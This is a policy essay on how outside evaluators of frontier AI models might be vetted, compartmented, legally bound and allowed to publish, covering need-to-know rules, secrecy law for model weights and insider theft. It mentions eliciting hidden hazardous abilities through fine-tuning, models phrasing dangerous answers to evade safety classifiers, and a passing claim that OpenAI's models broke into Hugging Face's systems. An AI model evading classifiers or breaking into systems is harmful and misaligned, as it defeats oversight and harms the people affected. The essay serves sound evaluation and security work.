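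On site, the four could do the prompting, fine-tuning and probing they had planned. They could leave with scores and error rates, which fit easily under the outbound limit. They could test whether the model can order materials on a copy of a laboratory supplier's website, but not whether it can order them from the real supplier.

The developer's employees would be watching the screens, so the team could hold back a second set of questions for a later test elsewhere. The team would have less freedom to follow up surprising results. If the probes gave a strange result in the third week and someone thought of a new way to measure it, the program for doing so might not be signed off before the visit ended.

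## Need to know, and evaluators who cannot say in advance what they need

After the example evaluator has passed vetting and entered the secure room, the developer could still refuse to show it a particular file. In a clearance regime, the need-to-know rule governs such refusals.

### Who decides what a cleared person sees

A clearance level caps the sensitivity of what a person may see, and need to know determines which information they can see within that limit. A military doctor with a Top Secret clearance can't read submarine patrol routes, because treating patients doesn't require knowing them.

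Executive Order 13526, issued by the Obama White House in 2009, sets three conditions for access to classified information. An agency must have found the person eligible, the person must have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and the person must need to know the information. The order defines that need as a determination that someone requires specific classified information to perform or assist in a lawful and authorised government function. An older order, *Access to Classified Information*, leaves the determination to an "authorized holder" of the information, who can be a close colleague or a senior official.

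For the most sensitive secrets, agencies divide the material into compartments and keep a list of named people for each, rather than relying on a colleague's judgement. The strictest version is the special access programme. Under the 2009 order, only a few department heads and their deputies can ordinarily create one. Unless a statute requires the programme, they must find that the threat to specific information is exceptional and that the normal rules won't protect it. They must also keep the number of people with access reasonably small and review the programme every year.

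The Department of Defense (DoD) arranges its programmes in tiers, with compartments and sub-compartments under broad "umbrellas", according to an instruction from DoD (2024). DoD's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) requires a single central record of everyone with access.

DoD's *Special Access Program Security Manual* (2025) explains how people are added to a programme's access list. Someone who already has access nominates the candidate and explains why the work requires access. Security staff or a programme manager checks the stated need, and another official approves or refuses the request. Some programmes have a fixed number of places, tied to particular posts. A person who goes to work elsewhere for more than 180 days normally comes off the list.

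Under national security clearance regimes, nobody may nominate themselves for access. If a developer adopted that rule, an evaluator who suspected that a relevant compartment existed would have to persuade an employee with access to it to nominate her.

A developer could also choose something lighter than a special access programme. Federal regulations (eCFR) define measures for cases where normal security doesn't control need to know strictly enough but such a programme isn't required. A simple list of names would suit twelve visiting evaluators better than the full Pentagon procedure.

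### Compartments for a model

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), describes compartments inside an AI company. From the middle of its five levels upwards, each compartment has a codeword, an access list and its own nondisclosure agreement, and software logs what passes between compartments.

In the report's hypothetical example, a researcher who chooses training data wants to know how a secret training recipe depends on the mix of data. Someone on the recipe's access list writes her a summary that leaves out the recipe. This works because she knows what to ask and the person answering has no reason to mislead her. It would work badly for an evaluator who wants to know what the developer has overlooked, because the people who overlooked it would be writing the summary.

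The table shows how compartments might look for a model under evaluation.

| Compartment | What it contains | Who would keep the list | Why an evaluator might need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model's files and the tools for fine-tuning it and reading its activations | Developer | To bring out hidden abilities |
| Training methods | Training data, code and records of experiments | Developer | To learn whether the developer removed dangerous biology from the data, or trained the model on the test |
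| Safeguards | Classifiers, monitoring rules and known ways round them | Developer | To judge what a determined user could obtain |
| Hazardous test questions | Questions about pathogens, with full answers | Evaluator | To score the model |
| Results | The model's answers, the scores and the methods that produced them | Both | To write the report |

Some material belongs in two compartments. As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, access to weights can reveal some of the methods used to train them. If an evaluator fine-tunes a model on hazardous questions and answers, the altered weights may contain part of the hazardous knowledge, so someone should delete that copy after the test.

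At RAND's strictest security level, a person may work in only one of the most sensitive compartments. An evaluator under that rule could study the weights or the safeguards but not both. She couldn't check, for instance, whether a fine-tuned model can phrase dangerous answers so that the developer's classifier misses them.

Compartments could also protect the evaluator's test questions from a developer that might train on them. Two named employees of the developer who have no part in training could do the screening that the SL5 draft requires, and the evaluator could deny everyone else at the company access to the questions.

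### The objection

The main argument against applying need to know to evaluators runs as follows:

1. Evaluators look for dangers that nobody has foreseen.
2. Need to know gives access only for purposes that someone can state beforehand.
3. The holder of a secret decides who needs it. Here the holder is the developer, which may lose money if the evaluator finds a danger.
4. Therefore evaluators will miss dangers the developer hasn't thought of, and the developer can keep them away from dangers it would prefer to hide.

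Premise 1 is only partly true. The example evaluator is checking for a danger that people have discussed for years, but it can't foresee how it will find the answer, including which layers it will need to read. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to adjust their scope as issues emerge, and a fixed list of files would prevent that.

The 9/11 Commission made much the same criticism as premise 2, writing that need to know assumes officials can tell in advance who will use a piece of information. In January 2000 the National Security Agency had information that would have helped identify Nawaf al Hazmi, later one of the hijackers, but had not distributed it. Other officials could have had it by asking, but nobody asked. In other cases an agency distributed information only through a compartmented channel, or someone asked for information and the holder couldn't share it. The commission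 also blamed incentives, because officials risked punishment for sharing secrets but not for withholding them.

The commission knew in hindsight which pieces of information mattered. Its examples show that compartments kept information from people who could have used it, but they do not show that wider sharing would have prevented the attacks.

Carefully defining the evaluator's function in broad terms can weaken premise 2. The 2009 order's definition of need to know doesn't require the function to be narrow. If a developer accepts "find out whether this model could help someone design a pathogen" as the function, the evaluator needs whatever bears on that question, so a request to read layer 40 wouldn't require a new justification.

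Evaluators still can't ask for something they don't know exists. The commission proposed that agencies first share a report in its least sensitive useful form, so that readers could see there was more to ask for, and keep an audit trail of every further query. A developer could similarly give evaluators a catalogue with a line describing each of its checkpoints, datasets, safeguards and internal tests, and would have to include the tests that went badly.

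Premise 3 is harder to answer. A government official who withholds a file at least works for the same government as the person asking. A developer about to release a model has revenue at stake, and it can defend almost any refusal on security grounds. OpenAI already decides which of its employees Apollo Research's team may approach freely. Even an honest developer can cause trouble, because an engineer who considers a failed experiment irrelevant will leave it out, and the evaluator won't know to object.

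### What compartments can save

Developers still have a good reason to limit what any one visitor sees. Over one weekend in June 1945, the courier Harry Gold collected atomic secrets from two Soviet spies who worked at Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs, a theoretical physicist with a broad view of the project, gave him a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. David Greenglass, an army machinist, gave him rough sketches of moulds for the explosives that compress the plutonium.

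Greenglass mostly saw what he needed for his work in the machine shop, which limited the loss. He also had little training in physics and might not have understood much more if he had seen it, so compartmentalization only partly explains why the loss was limited.

An evaluator with access to everything would be in a position like Fuchs's. That is a reason to have few such evaluators and to choose them carefully, but not to have none, because Fuchs's understanding of how the project's parts fitted together also made him useful to it.

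### Access that doesn't depend on the developer's consent

Some overseers have a standing need to know because of their job. The Pentagon's inspector general can see records regardless of how they are classified, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Inspector General Has Unrestricted Access to Classified Info*. No officer, employee or contractor may refuse the inspector general's request. Only the secretary of defense can limit this access, for certain sensitive matters, and must then justify the decision to Congress. The Federation of American Scientists' *DoD* (2017) describes a similar right for the department's senior intelligence oversight official, whose access extends to every compartment.

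The same principle once covered more junior staff. In a 2013 instruction, since replaced, DoD wrote that eligible employees with audit, investigative or oversight duties "must be deemed to have need to know" for special access programmes. Their access can still be limited. DoD's 2024 policy calls for a process that gives auditors and inspectors the level of information their duties require while limiting the need for detailed briefings.

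Agreements between states and the International Atomic Energy Agency give nuclear inspectors standing access. Under the agency's Additional Protocol, inspectors can ask to visit a location at 24 hours' notice, or less in some cases. The state may cover sensitive equipment, as long as the inspectors can still answer the question they came to settle. An AI developer could similarly hide unrelated product plans while showing an evaluator the training records she asked for.

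Inspectors general are backed by statute and nuclear inspectors by treaty, while an outside evaluator usually has only a contract with the company it examines. That contract could still copy the inspector general's terms. Anything that bears on the risk under test would count as needed, and only the chief executive could refuse it, in writing, with a copy to the board and a mention in the public report. A developer that disliked the result could hire a different evaluator next time, so these terms would work better if a regulator or an industry agreement required them of every developer.

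Someone also has to settle disputes about what is relevant to the risk. The Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees the American classification system, can inspect agencies' programmes. If an agency head thinks that showing it some category of secrets would be exceptionally dangerous, he has 60 days to send the president a written justification, and access stays blocked until the president responds.

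A 20-business-day evaluation would end before that deadline, so an arbiter for AI evaluations would have to rule within a day or two, and the evaluation period should pause until the ruling. The two sides could agree on the arbiter before work starts and share the cost. The arbiter would need vetting as strict as the evaluators' and enough technical knowledge to tell a real security concern from an excuse, and few people meet both requirements.

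A developer may find it easier to grant broad access to two people than to twelve. For special access programmes, the 2009 order allows an agency head to limit access within the oversight office to the director and one other employee or, for extraordinarily sensitive programmes, to the director alone. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing certain sensitive material to only part of an audit team, on site and under a restrictive nondisclosure agreement.

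The order lets agencies waive need to know for historians, who can't list in advance which documents will matter. The agency must determine in writing that access is consistent with national security, and must take steps to protect the information. An evaluator exploring a model's internals has a similar difficulty saying in advance what they will need, although losing a new model is usually more dangerous than losing an old file.

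For the example evaluator, these arrangements work best together. Two of the twelve would have standing access to everything that bears on pathogen risk, the other ten would be on narrower lists, and an arbiter would rule on refusals. The two would be obvious targets for a foreign intelligence service. They might also lack a skill that one of their colleagues has, so they should be able to add a named specialist for a particular problem without restarting the whole process.

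### What evaluators may publish

People who learn secrets usually agree to prepublication review, in which the government reads what they write about the subject before they publish it. Under the DoD manual, people who leave a special access programme remain bound by their agreement unless the department specifically tells them in writing that they are released.

The leading case on prepublication review is *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without first submitting it for the agency review that his employment agreement required. For the purposes of the case, the government conceded that the book contained no classified information. The Supreme Court still made him surrender his earnings from it, because he had broken a relationship of trust by skipping the review. Three justices dissented, warning that an agency could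 use review to delay a critical work or to push for changes that secrecy didn't require.

An evaluator who signed a similar agreement with an agency could therefore be penalized for publishing a harmless paper. Research papers rarely earn money, so losing the earnings would hardly matter, but losing access to future models could end a career in the field. *Snepp* rested on the government's interest in protecting intelligence, so a private developer couldn't count on the same treatment from a court. The developer could still write a review clause into its contract and sue for breach, or not invite the evaluator back.

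A fair clause would let the developer request cuts only to protect specific secrets or to keep dangerous instructions out of print. It would set a deadline after which the evaluator could publish, and it would send disagreements to the arbiter. Brundage and colleagues would also let companies correct factual errors, but prevent them from unduly influencing the conclusions.

The usual compromise for sensitive findings is a public summary with a secret annex. In the version Brundage and colleagues describe, the company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, receive the full audit report, while outsiders get a summary or a redacted copy. The developer can then fix a fault without making it public. But readers of the summary can't tell whether it matches the annex, so someone independent should read both and check.

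The public half can disappear quickly. In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly told the government's AI testing centre to stop publishing reports on leading models' capabilities (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). By November the centre's officials had been told to report informally to a White House office, two former officials said (ABC News, 2026, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*). Some critics feared that the centre's findings could be altered or muted to suit the industry.

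The framework under which companies voluntarily submit models for government testing is also secret. The White House finalised it in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that officials later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite an agreement with the nonprofit. Outsiders can't judge whether the government's tests are any good if they can see neither the method nor the results.

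De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, sensibly proposes that classification protect specific technical findings, but not the existence, duration or outcome of a review. She also proposes publishing yearly statistics on the models reviewed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues more generally that the public shouldn't have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs solely on trust in institutions. Even under De Mooy's rule, scientists could not repeat a test, because they would lack the questions, the training examples and the model.

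### The report on pathogen risks

The example evaluator might find that the helpful-only model answers few of the hazardous questions, but answers most of them after light fine-tuning on harmless biology. That would be a sign that the model already had the knowledge.

The public summary should state that result and give the team's judgement of how much the model could help someone with a biology degree. It should describe the kinds of tests, the access the team had, anything the developer refused to show, and how many passages it had cut. The annex would contain the questions, the model's answers, the organisms involved, the training set and the settings. An attacker could use a list of the questions the model got right to work out which steps he could safely leave to it.

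The developer might ask the team to remove the words "after light fine-tuning", on the grounds that they give a thief an idea. The arbiter should refuse, because a thief would try fine-tuning anyway, and without those words readers would think the model safer than it is. But the exact contents of the training set belong in the annex, because they could save a thief weeks of work.

Another vetted team should be able to repeat the test with the annex and the same checkpoint, so the developer would have to keep that checkpoint after release. Researchers without access could try the harmless part of the method on a model with public weights. They would learn whether the technique works in general, but would still have to trust the two teams about the developer's model.

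If the team found that someone was already using the model to prepare an attack, it couldn't wait for a review. The 2009 order lets agencies disclose classified information to people who aren't eligible for it when there is an imminent threat to life. The evaluator's contract should likewise name a public official the team can call without asking the developer first.

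## Secrecy law: whether private weights can be covered, and what the penalties reach

An evaluator who gave away a developer's weights could face prosecution for hacking or stealing trade secrets, but probably not for leaking classified information. Under the current rules, officials usually can't classify private weights.

### The gap in the classification order

Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets four conditions for classifying information. An official with classification authority must make the decision. The information must be owned or controlled by the US government, or produced by or for it. It must concern one of eight subjects, which include weapons of mass destruction and scientific or technological matters relating to national security. The official must also be able to describe the damage disclosure could do.

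The weights of a model that can help design a pathogen could meet every condition except the second, because a company that trains a model with its own money on its own computers owns the result. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* describes the purpose of classification policy as protecting "government-held information".

The president could delete the ownership condition because it is in an executive order, not a statute. But a company with no government contract could argue that only Congress can impose secrecy on its property, since *Egan* concerned the government's own secrets. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) similarly argues that courts would require a clear grant of authority from Congress before an agency could classify private AI research, and that no such authority exists.

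### Weights under a government contract

An agency that pays a developer to train a model can classify the weights, because the developer produced them for the government. If an agency fine-tunes a commercial model on classified documents, it can also classify the altered copy, because that copy may contain secrets, but the developer's original stays unclassified.

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) cites a War Department announcement of agreements with leading AI companies to put their models on classified networks. Such an agreement doesn't by itself make the weights classified, just as installing a word processor on a classified network doesn't make the word processor classified.

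The order doesn't define "control", so an agency might negotiate power over who may see the developer's master copy and then argue that the government controls that copy. A developer that sells the model to the public would have good reason to refuse, since its own engineers would need clearances to keep working on the model. The idea suits a model that the developer keeps internal and the government badly wants to protect.

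A contract can also bring an evaluator's findings under the order. A contractor who produces information that seems to need classification must protect it and send it to the responsible agency. The agency has 30 days to decide whether to classify it, and the evaluation could be over by then.

The order bars officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition. They also may not classify it if there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy. An evaluator with authorised access who thought a finding was wrongly classified could challenge the decision and appeal to an interagency panel, but the order creates no rights she could enforce in court.

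### Restricted Data and the hydrogen bomb article

The Atomic Energy Act goes further than the executive order, because it covers private information from the moment someone creates it. Lawyers call this information "born secret". The Act's term is Restricted Data, which means all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, or the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. A physicist who worked out a new bomb design at home would be producing Restricted Data, even if she had never held a clearance.

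*AI "Born Secret"?*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, argues that a model that gives instructions for building a nuclear bomb may be communicating Restricted Data under the Act, and that liability is likely even if the model assembled the instructions from public sources. The claim about liability seems too strong, because the main offence requires an intention to harm the United States or help a foreign nation, or at least reason to believe that the data will be used that way. A developer that trained on public text and tried to block such answers would have a good defence.

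It is less clear whether the weights themselves could be Restricted Data. The Act's offences cover any document or "instrument" that incorporates the data, and a file of weights from which someone can extract a bomb design arguably does. But the government would then have to treat the whole model as a nuclear secret, including the parts unrelated to nuclear weapons, and everyone who handled the weights would need authorisation. The Act does not cover biology or hacking, so it would not apply to the example evaluator's pathogen test.

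The courts have directly considered born-secret information only once, in *United States v. The Progressive* (1979). The magazine planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer had no clearance and had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. The government asked a federal judge in Wisconsin to stop publication, and he did. He reasoned that the risk of contributing to a nuclear war outweighed the damage a mistaken ban would do to free speech.

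Months later another newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter with much of the same information. The government dropped the case before a higher court could rule, and the magazine published its article. Mark and Scher point out that one district judge's decision doesn't bind other courts, and that nobody knows whether the Supreme Court would have upheld it. The ban also became useless once a second source had the secret, and a file that anyone can copy would spread even faster.

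### Invention secrecy orders

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also covers private work. When someone applies for a patent, defence agencies can inspect the application. If an agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the patent office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. The order lasts up to a year, and the office can renew it. Inventors who obey can claim compensation. Breaking the order can lead to two years in prison.

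A secrecy order under the Invention Secrecy Act requires a patent application, and developers have little reason to file one for weights. A patent grants exclusive rights in exchange for publishing how the invention works, but developers protect weights by keeping them secret. The Act could cover a new training method if the developer tried to patent it, so it might protect some of the algorithmic insights that embedded evaluators pick up, but not the weight files they could steal.

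### A new statute and the First Amendment

Congress could create a category of protected weights that doesn't depend on who owns them. The law would have to survive a First Amendment challenge, and whether it does may depend on what it keeps secret.

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged rules that required a licence to publish his encryption program. A federal appeals court treated source code, which people write and read, as protected speech, but didn't extend that protection to object code, which machines run. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code because people don't express ideas to one another in trillions of parameters.

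The *Bernstein* ruling isn't binding, but *The open weight paradox*, a forum post about export rules, argues that free-speech protections for code are an obstacle to restricting published weights. An evaluator who leaked weights would have a weaker free-speech claim than a publisher. She would be giving away someone else's unpublished files after promising to protect them, which looks much more like theft than speech.

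A law that classified research or evaluation reports would be far more vulnerable. Courts presume that a prior restraint, an order that stops someone from publishing, is unconstitutional. In 1971 the government tried to stop the *New York Times* from printing the Pentagon Papers, but failed to show that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that AI had not yet demonstrated any comparable destruction. OpenAI's models have since broken into Hugging Face's systems, which gives the government better evidence, but a break-in at one company falls far short of irreparable damage to the nation.

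Even with a statute, an agency would need time to write the rules. White House review of a draft can take 90 days, public comment another 30 to 60, and a second review up to 90 more. By then developers may have replaced the models that prompted the rules. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from much of this process, and existing law already exempts some military and emergency rules from public comment.

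They also warn against relying on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct scarce goods to national defence. The Act is meant to secure supplies, whereas secrecy restricts access to something that anyone could copy. The government has also used another power over private models, probably export-control law. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

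The safest statute would cover only weights, and perhaps material that would let someone reproduce a dangerous ability. An agency would notify a developer that a particular model was protected, so that every evaluator knew this before working with it. The offence would be copying or transferring the files without permission.

### What the existing offences require

The main American secrecy offences date from the Espionage Act of 1917. Section 793 of the U.S. Code covers gathering, transmitting or losing information "relating to the national defense" and doesn't mention classification. Section 794 covers passing such information to foreign governments. Section 798 covers only classified information about codes and communications intelligence. The Atomic Energy Act has its own offences, including communicating Restricted Data.

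| Offence | Conduct | State of mind | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 793(d) | Someone with lawful access gives defence information to a person not entitled to it, or keeps it after an official demands it | Wilful; for information as opposed to documents, also reason to believe it could injure the United States or help a foreign nation | 10 years |
| Section 793(f) | Someone entrusted with defence information lets it be removed, lost or stolen, or doesn't promptly report a known loss | Gross negligence for the loss; knowledge of the loss for the failure to report | 10 years |
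| Section 794(a) | Giving defence information to a foreign government or its representatives or citizens | Intent or reason to believe that it will injure the United States or help a foreign nation | Life, or death in limited cases |
| Section 798 | Disclosing classified information about codes or communications intelligence | Knowing and wilful | 10 years |
| Communicating Restricted Data | Giving it to anyone | Intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation | Life |
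| Communicating Restricted Data, lesser form | Giving it to anyone | Reason to believe that it will be used in those ways | 10 years |

Because section 793 doesn't mention classification, a prosecutor could try to apply it to private weights that the armed forces rely on. The Supreme Court has read "national defense" broadly enough to include activities of national preparedness. But courts also generally ask whether the government has kept the information closely held, and it can hardly have done so with a file that belongs to a company. Also, no government rule determines who is "entitled to receive" a private company's weights. Both objections would be much weaker if the weights were produced under a classified contract.

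Section 798 would apply to weights only in unusual cases, such as a classified model that an agency uses to analyse intercepted messages. Unlike section 793, it makes an exception for information that a congressional committee lawfully demands.

Penalties for the nuclear offences vary widely. Under the U.S. Code section *Receipt of Restricted Data*, someone who acquires Restricted Data to help a foreign nation can be imprisoned for life. But a government contractor who knowingly passes it to an unauthorised person, without that purpose or reason to expect harm, faces only a fine of up to $12,500.

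### The SF-312 agreement

Before people see classified information, they sign Standard Form 312, a nondisclosure agreement with the US government. They promise not to disclose the information without authorisation, and to return it when an official asks or when their access ends. The duty lasts for life unless the government releases them in writing. If they break the agreement, the government can revoke their clearance, seek a court order to stop further disclosure and claim anything they earned from the leak.

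The form lists the criminal laws that the signer might break, including sections 793, 794 and 798, but doesn't itself create a crime. Because of the list, a signer who leaks can hardly claim not to have known that it was illegal, which helps prosecutors prove wilfulness.

The nondisclosure agreement that clearance holders sign covers only classified information, so signing it would not bind an evaluator to protect private weights. A developer could copy most of its terms into a contract and replace the secrecy laws it lists with trade-secret laws. The developer should also copy the clause that preserves people's legal rights to report wrongdoing to Congress and inspectors general, and adapt it to name equivalent officials for AI.

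### The British offences

Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989 punishes unauthorised disclosure by Crown servants and government contractors. It covers subjects such as defence, intelligence and international relations. Outside the intelligence services, prosecutors must usually prove that the disclosure was damaging. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. A researcher at the UK AI Security Institute could fall under the Act, but one employed by a private developer normally wouldn't.

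The UK's National Security Act 2023 could cover the weights of a dangerous private model. The Act makes it an offence, punishable by up to life imprisonment, to obtain or disclose "protected information" for a purpose that a person knows, or ought to know, is prejudicial to the country's safety or interests. Information is protected if someone restricts access to it to protect those interests, or if it would be reasonable to expect such a restriction. It doesn't have to belong to the government or be marked as classified.

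The broad definition applies only if the person acts for a foreign power or intends to benefit one. A separate offence covers trade secrets taken for a foreign power. It carries a maximum sentence of 14 years and doesn't require prosecutors to prove a purpose prejudicial to Britain. The Act therefore punishes spying on private developers severely without making every leak from them an official secrets case. American lawmakers could usefully copy this approach.

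### Four evaluators

Suppose one of the twelve evaluators sells a developer's weights to a foreign state. If the government had classified the weights, he could face life in prison under section 794. If they are private, he could still face 15 years under the Economic Espionage Act, a trade-secret law. A jury convicted a former Google engineer under that act for stealing AI secrets. He could also face life in prison under the British statute. Secrecy law would add years to his sentence, but selling the weights is a serious crime even without it.

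A second evaluator posts the weights online because she thinks no company should control such a powerful model. If the weights count as defence information, section 793(d) applies, and her motive is no defence. The case is less certain with private weights, because the ordinary trade-secret offence, which carries up to ten years in prison, requires that she intended to benefit someone economically. She could argue that she wanted to make a political point, and prosecutors might reply that everyone who downloaded the model benefited. She has done at least as much damage as the man who sold his copy, so this is the clearest gap for a new statute to fill.

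The third evaluator copies the weights to a badly secured server, and a hacker finds them. An ordinary mistake isn't a crime under section 793(f), but gross negligence can be, with a maximum sentence of ten years. A court might have to decide whether a file has been "removed" or "stolen" when the original is still in place. If the evaluator discovers the theft and doesn't report it, that is a separate offence with the same maximum. With private weights, he would normally face dismissal and a claim for breach of contract. In Britain, a government contractor who fails to take reasonable care of a protected document can get up to three months in prison.

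Prosecutors have rarely used the gross negligence offence, and fear of it could make people hide mistakes. A developer needs to hear about a loss within hours so that it can close the route and warn the government. A new law should punish delay in reporting more severely than the original carelessness, and promise leniency to anyone who reports their mistake immediately.

The fourth evaluator releases no weights but tells a journalist that the model can guide a novice through making a pathogen and that the developer plans to release it anyway. If the model and the findings are private, she has probably broken her nondisclosure agreement, and the developer could sue. If an agency has classified the findings, she could face up to ten years in prison. A prosecutor would argue that she revealed to foreign governments which model was worth stealing. She could reply that they already knew frontier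 models were valuable and that she gave away no dangerous instructions, but she might have to do so at a criminal trial.

### How much the threat of prison deters

Criminologists generally find that the chance of getting caught deters people more than the length of the sentence does. Raising the seller's maximum from 15 years to life may therefore matter less than logging every access to the weights. Either sentence would do little to deter a spy who plans to leave the country before anyone checks the logs.

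Leak trials are also rare. Mark and Scher explain that a public trial can confirm or reveal further secrets, so agencies often prefer to dismiss the leaker or withdraw their clearance. Ben-Ami Kadish, whom the FBI arrested in 2008, had passed roughly 150 documents to an Israeli agent, including Restricted Data about nuclear weapons. He received a $50,000 fine and no prison sentence. But Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guardsman who shared Top Secret documents in an online chat group, got 15 years in 2024.

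Trials over stolen weights might be easier because prosecutors could compare digital fingerprints of the stolen file and the developer's copy without showing the jury the contents. They might still have to reveal how investigators traced the thief.

American penalties have even less effect on a foreign government than on the agent it recruited, because a prison sentence punishes only the agent. Sanctions or diplomatic retaliation might harm the government itself. Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets as the field's top priority.

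### Warnings and the public interest

Neither the Espionage Act nor the Official Secrets Act lets a defendant avoid conviction by showing that a disclosure served the public interest. Defenders of this rule argue that an individual evaluator can't know everything the government knows and may misjudge the harm of a disclosure that can't be undone. They add that she can report the danger through official channels instead.

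The first argument is convincing for weights. An evaluator can warn people that a model helps with pathogens without giving them the model, so a law against releasing weights doesn't prevent useful warnings. The argument is much less convincing for a statement that a danger exists, because readers can't build a weapon from that statement and may need it to judge whether the developer or the government is acting responsibly.

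The official channels also fit AI evaluators badly. American law protects some people who report classified information to inspectors general or Congress, but many of the protections concern violations of law or misconduct in government. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that a developer could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law. It also describes protection for contractors as unsettled. California's later AI safety law protects certain employees of developers, but probably not evaluators employed by a separate nonprofit.

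Federal trade-secret law gives immunity to people who disclose a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. The fourth evaluator couldn't rely on this immunity, because she went to a journalist and the danger may not have involved any violation. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that whistleblowing deserves more attention in AI because trade secrecy and opaque systems can prevent other forms of disclosure. Classifying the findings would add another, more frightening barrier.

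Secrecy law can pressure people to stay silent even when prosecutions are rare. An evaluator with a family and a career may keep quiet because she can't tell whether a conversation is legal, and her employer's lawyer will probably advise her to. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* warns more broadly that treating frontier AI as a security matter limits public debate and gives most people outside Silicon Valley and a small part of Washington little say.

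Canada gives people permanently bound to secrecy a limited public-interest defence. To use it, they must usually have reported the problem internally and then to an independent review body, and given each a reasonable time to respond. A court then weighs the public interest in disclosure against the harm. But the defence applies only to disclosures that reveal a crime by an official, so it would not protect someone who revealed a danger that involved no crime. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended a broader public-interest defence in 2020.

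Congress could adopt the Canadian steps for evaluators without requiring that the disclosure reveal a crime. An evaluator who had reported a serious danger to a named official and received no adequate response within a few days could describe it publicly, provided she left out weights and usable instructions. If the danger was immediate, she wouldn't have to wait. A dishonest evaluator might use the defence to embarrass a developer with an exaggerated claim, but the developer could rebut it with evidence, whereas it can't retrieve stolen weights.

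## How much theft the regime would prevent

A developer that required clearances for outside evaluators would be relying on an argument with four premises:

1. People with authorised access are one of the main routes by which a thief could get the weights.
2. Outside evaluators add materially to that risk.
3. A clearance keeps out or deters people who would steal.
4. No cheaper measure works as well.

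The first premise is probably true and the third is partly true. The second and fourth depend largely on the developer's choices, such as how many of its staff can access the weights and whether evaluators may take a copy away.

### Theft by people with access

An employee committed the best-known theft from an American AI company. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology* describes how Linwei Ding, a software engineer, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of Google's confidential material to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. Meanwhile, he was discussing a senior job with one Chinese technology company and founding another. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

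A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts, which carry a 15-year maximum sentence, because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft counts stand, though Ding is appealing. He received a prison sentence of one day less than a year (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). The judge thought the evidence showed an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" theft, in the words of Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Even so, Ding kept his job for more than a year and a half after the first upload.

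Ding took designs for chips and data-centre software, not weights. The known leaks of weights are closer to the evaluators' situation, because the copies apparently came from outsiders whom the developers had trusted with the files. In 2023 someone posted Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. In early 2024 the chief executive of Mistral, a French AI company, said that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models. RAND counts at least one of these leaks, and arguably both, as an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time.

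The developers clearly expect more attempts. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for jobs that involve watching its own staff. Meta keeps its most advanced AI team in a building that other employees can't enter. Companies tend to list every conceivable risk in a stock-market filing, but Anthropic also stated in its filing that people using false identities had already tried to get jobs there. It warned that states and competitors could pressure staff after they join.

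North Korean IT workers have taken remote jobs at American companies under stolen names, mainly to earn money for their government. In 2025 a federal court sentenced Christina Chapman to eight and a half years in prison for running the workers' laptops from her home in Arizona, in a scheme that reached more than 300 companies. An in-person identity check would stop most such applicants, with no need for a clearance. An evaluator who arrives on site with longtime colleagues is also hard to impersonate.

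None of this shows how often insiders steal from AI companies compared with hackers. The government was the victim in 83.3 percent of the espionage cases counted by the Cato Institute (2021), a libertarian think tank, and businesses were the victims in only 16.3 percent, so most of what researchers know about spies comes from people who spied on the government.

### Twenty evaluators and three thousand employees

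An illustrative sum shows when outside evaluators matter. Suppose that $N$ employees and 20 evaluators can reach the weights, and that each evaluator is $r$ times as likely as an employee to steal them in a given year. The evaluators' share of the total risk is

$$\frac{20r}{20r + N}.$$

The numbers in the table are invented.

| Employees with access | Evaluators' share if they are as risky as employees | Evaluators' share if they are ten times as risky |
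|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.7% | 6% |
| 50 | 29% | 80% |

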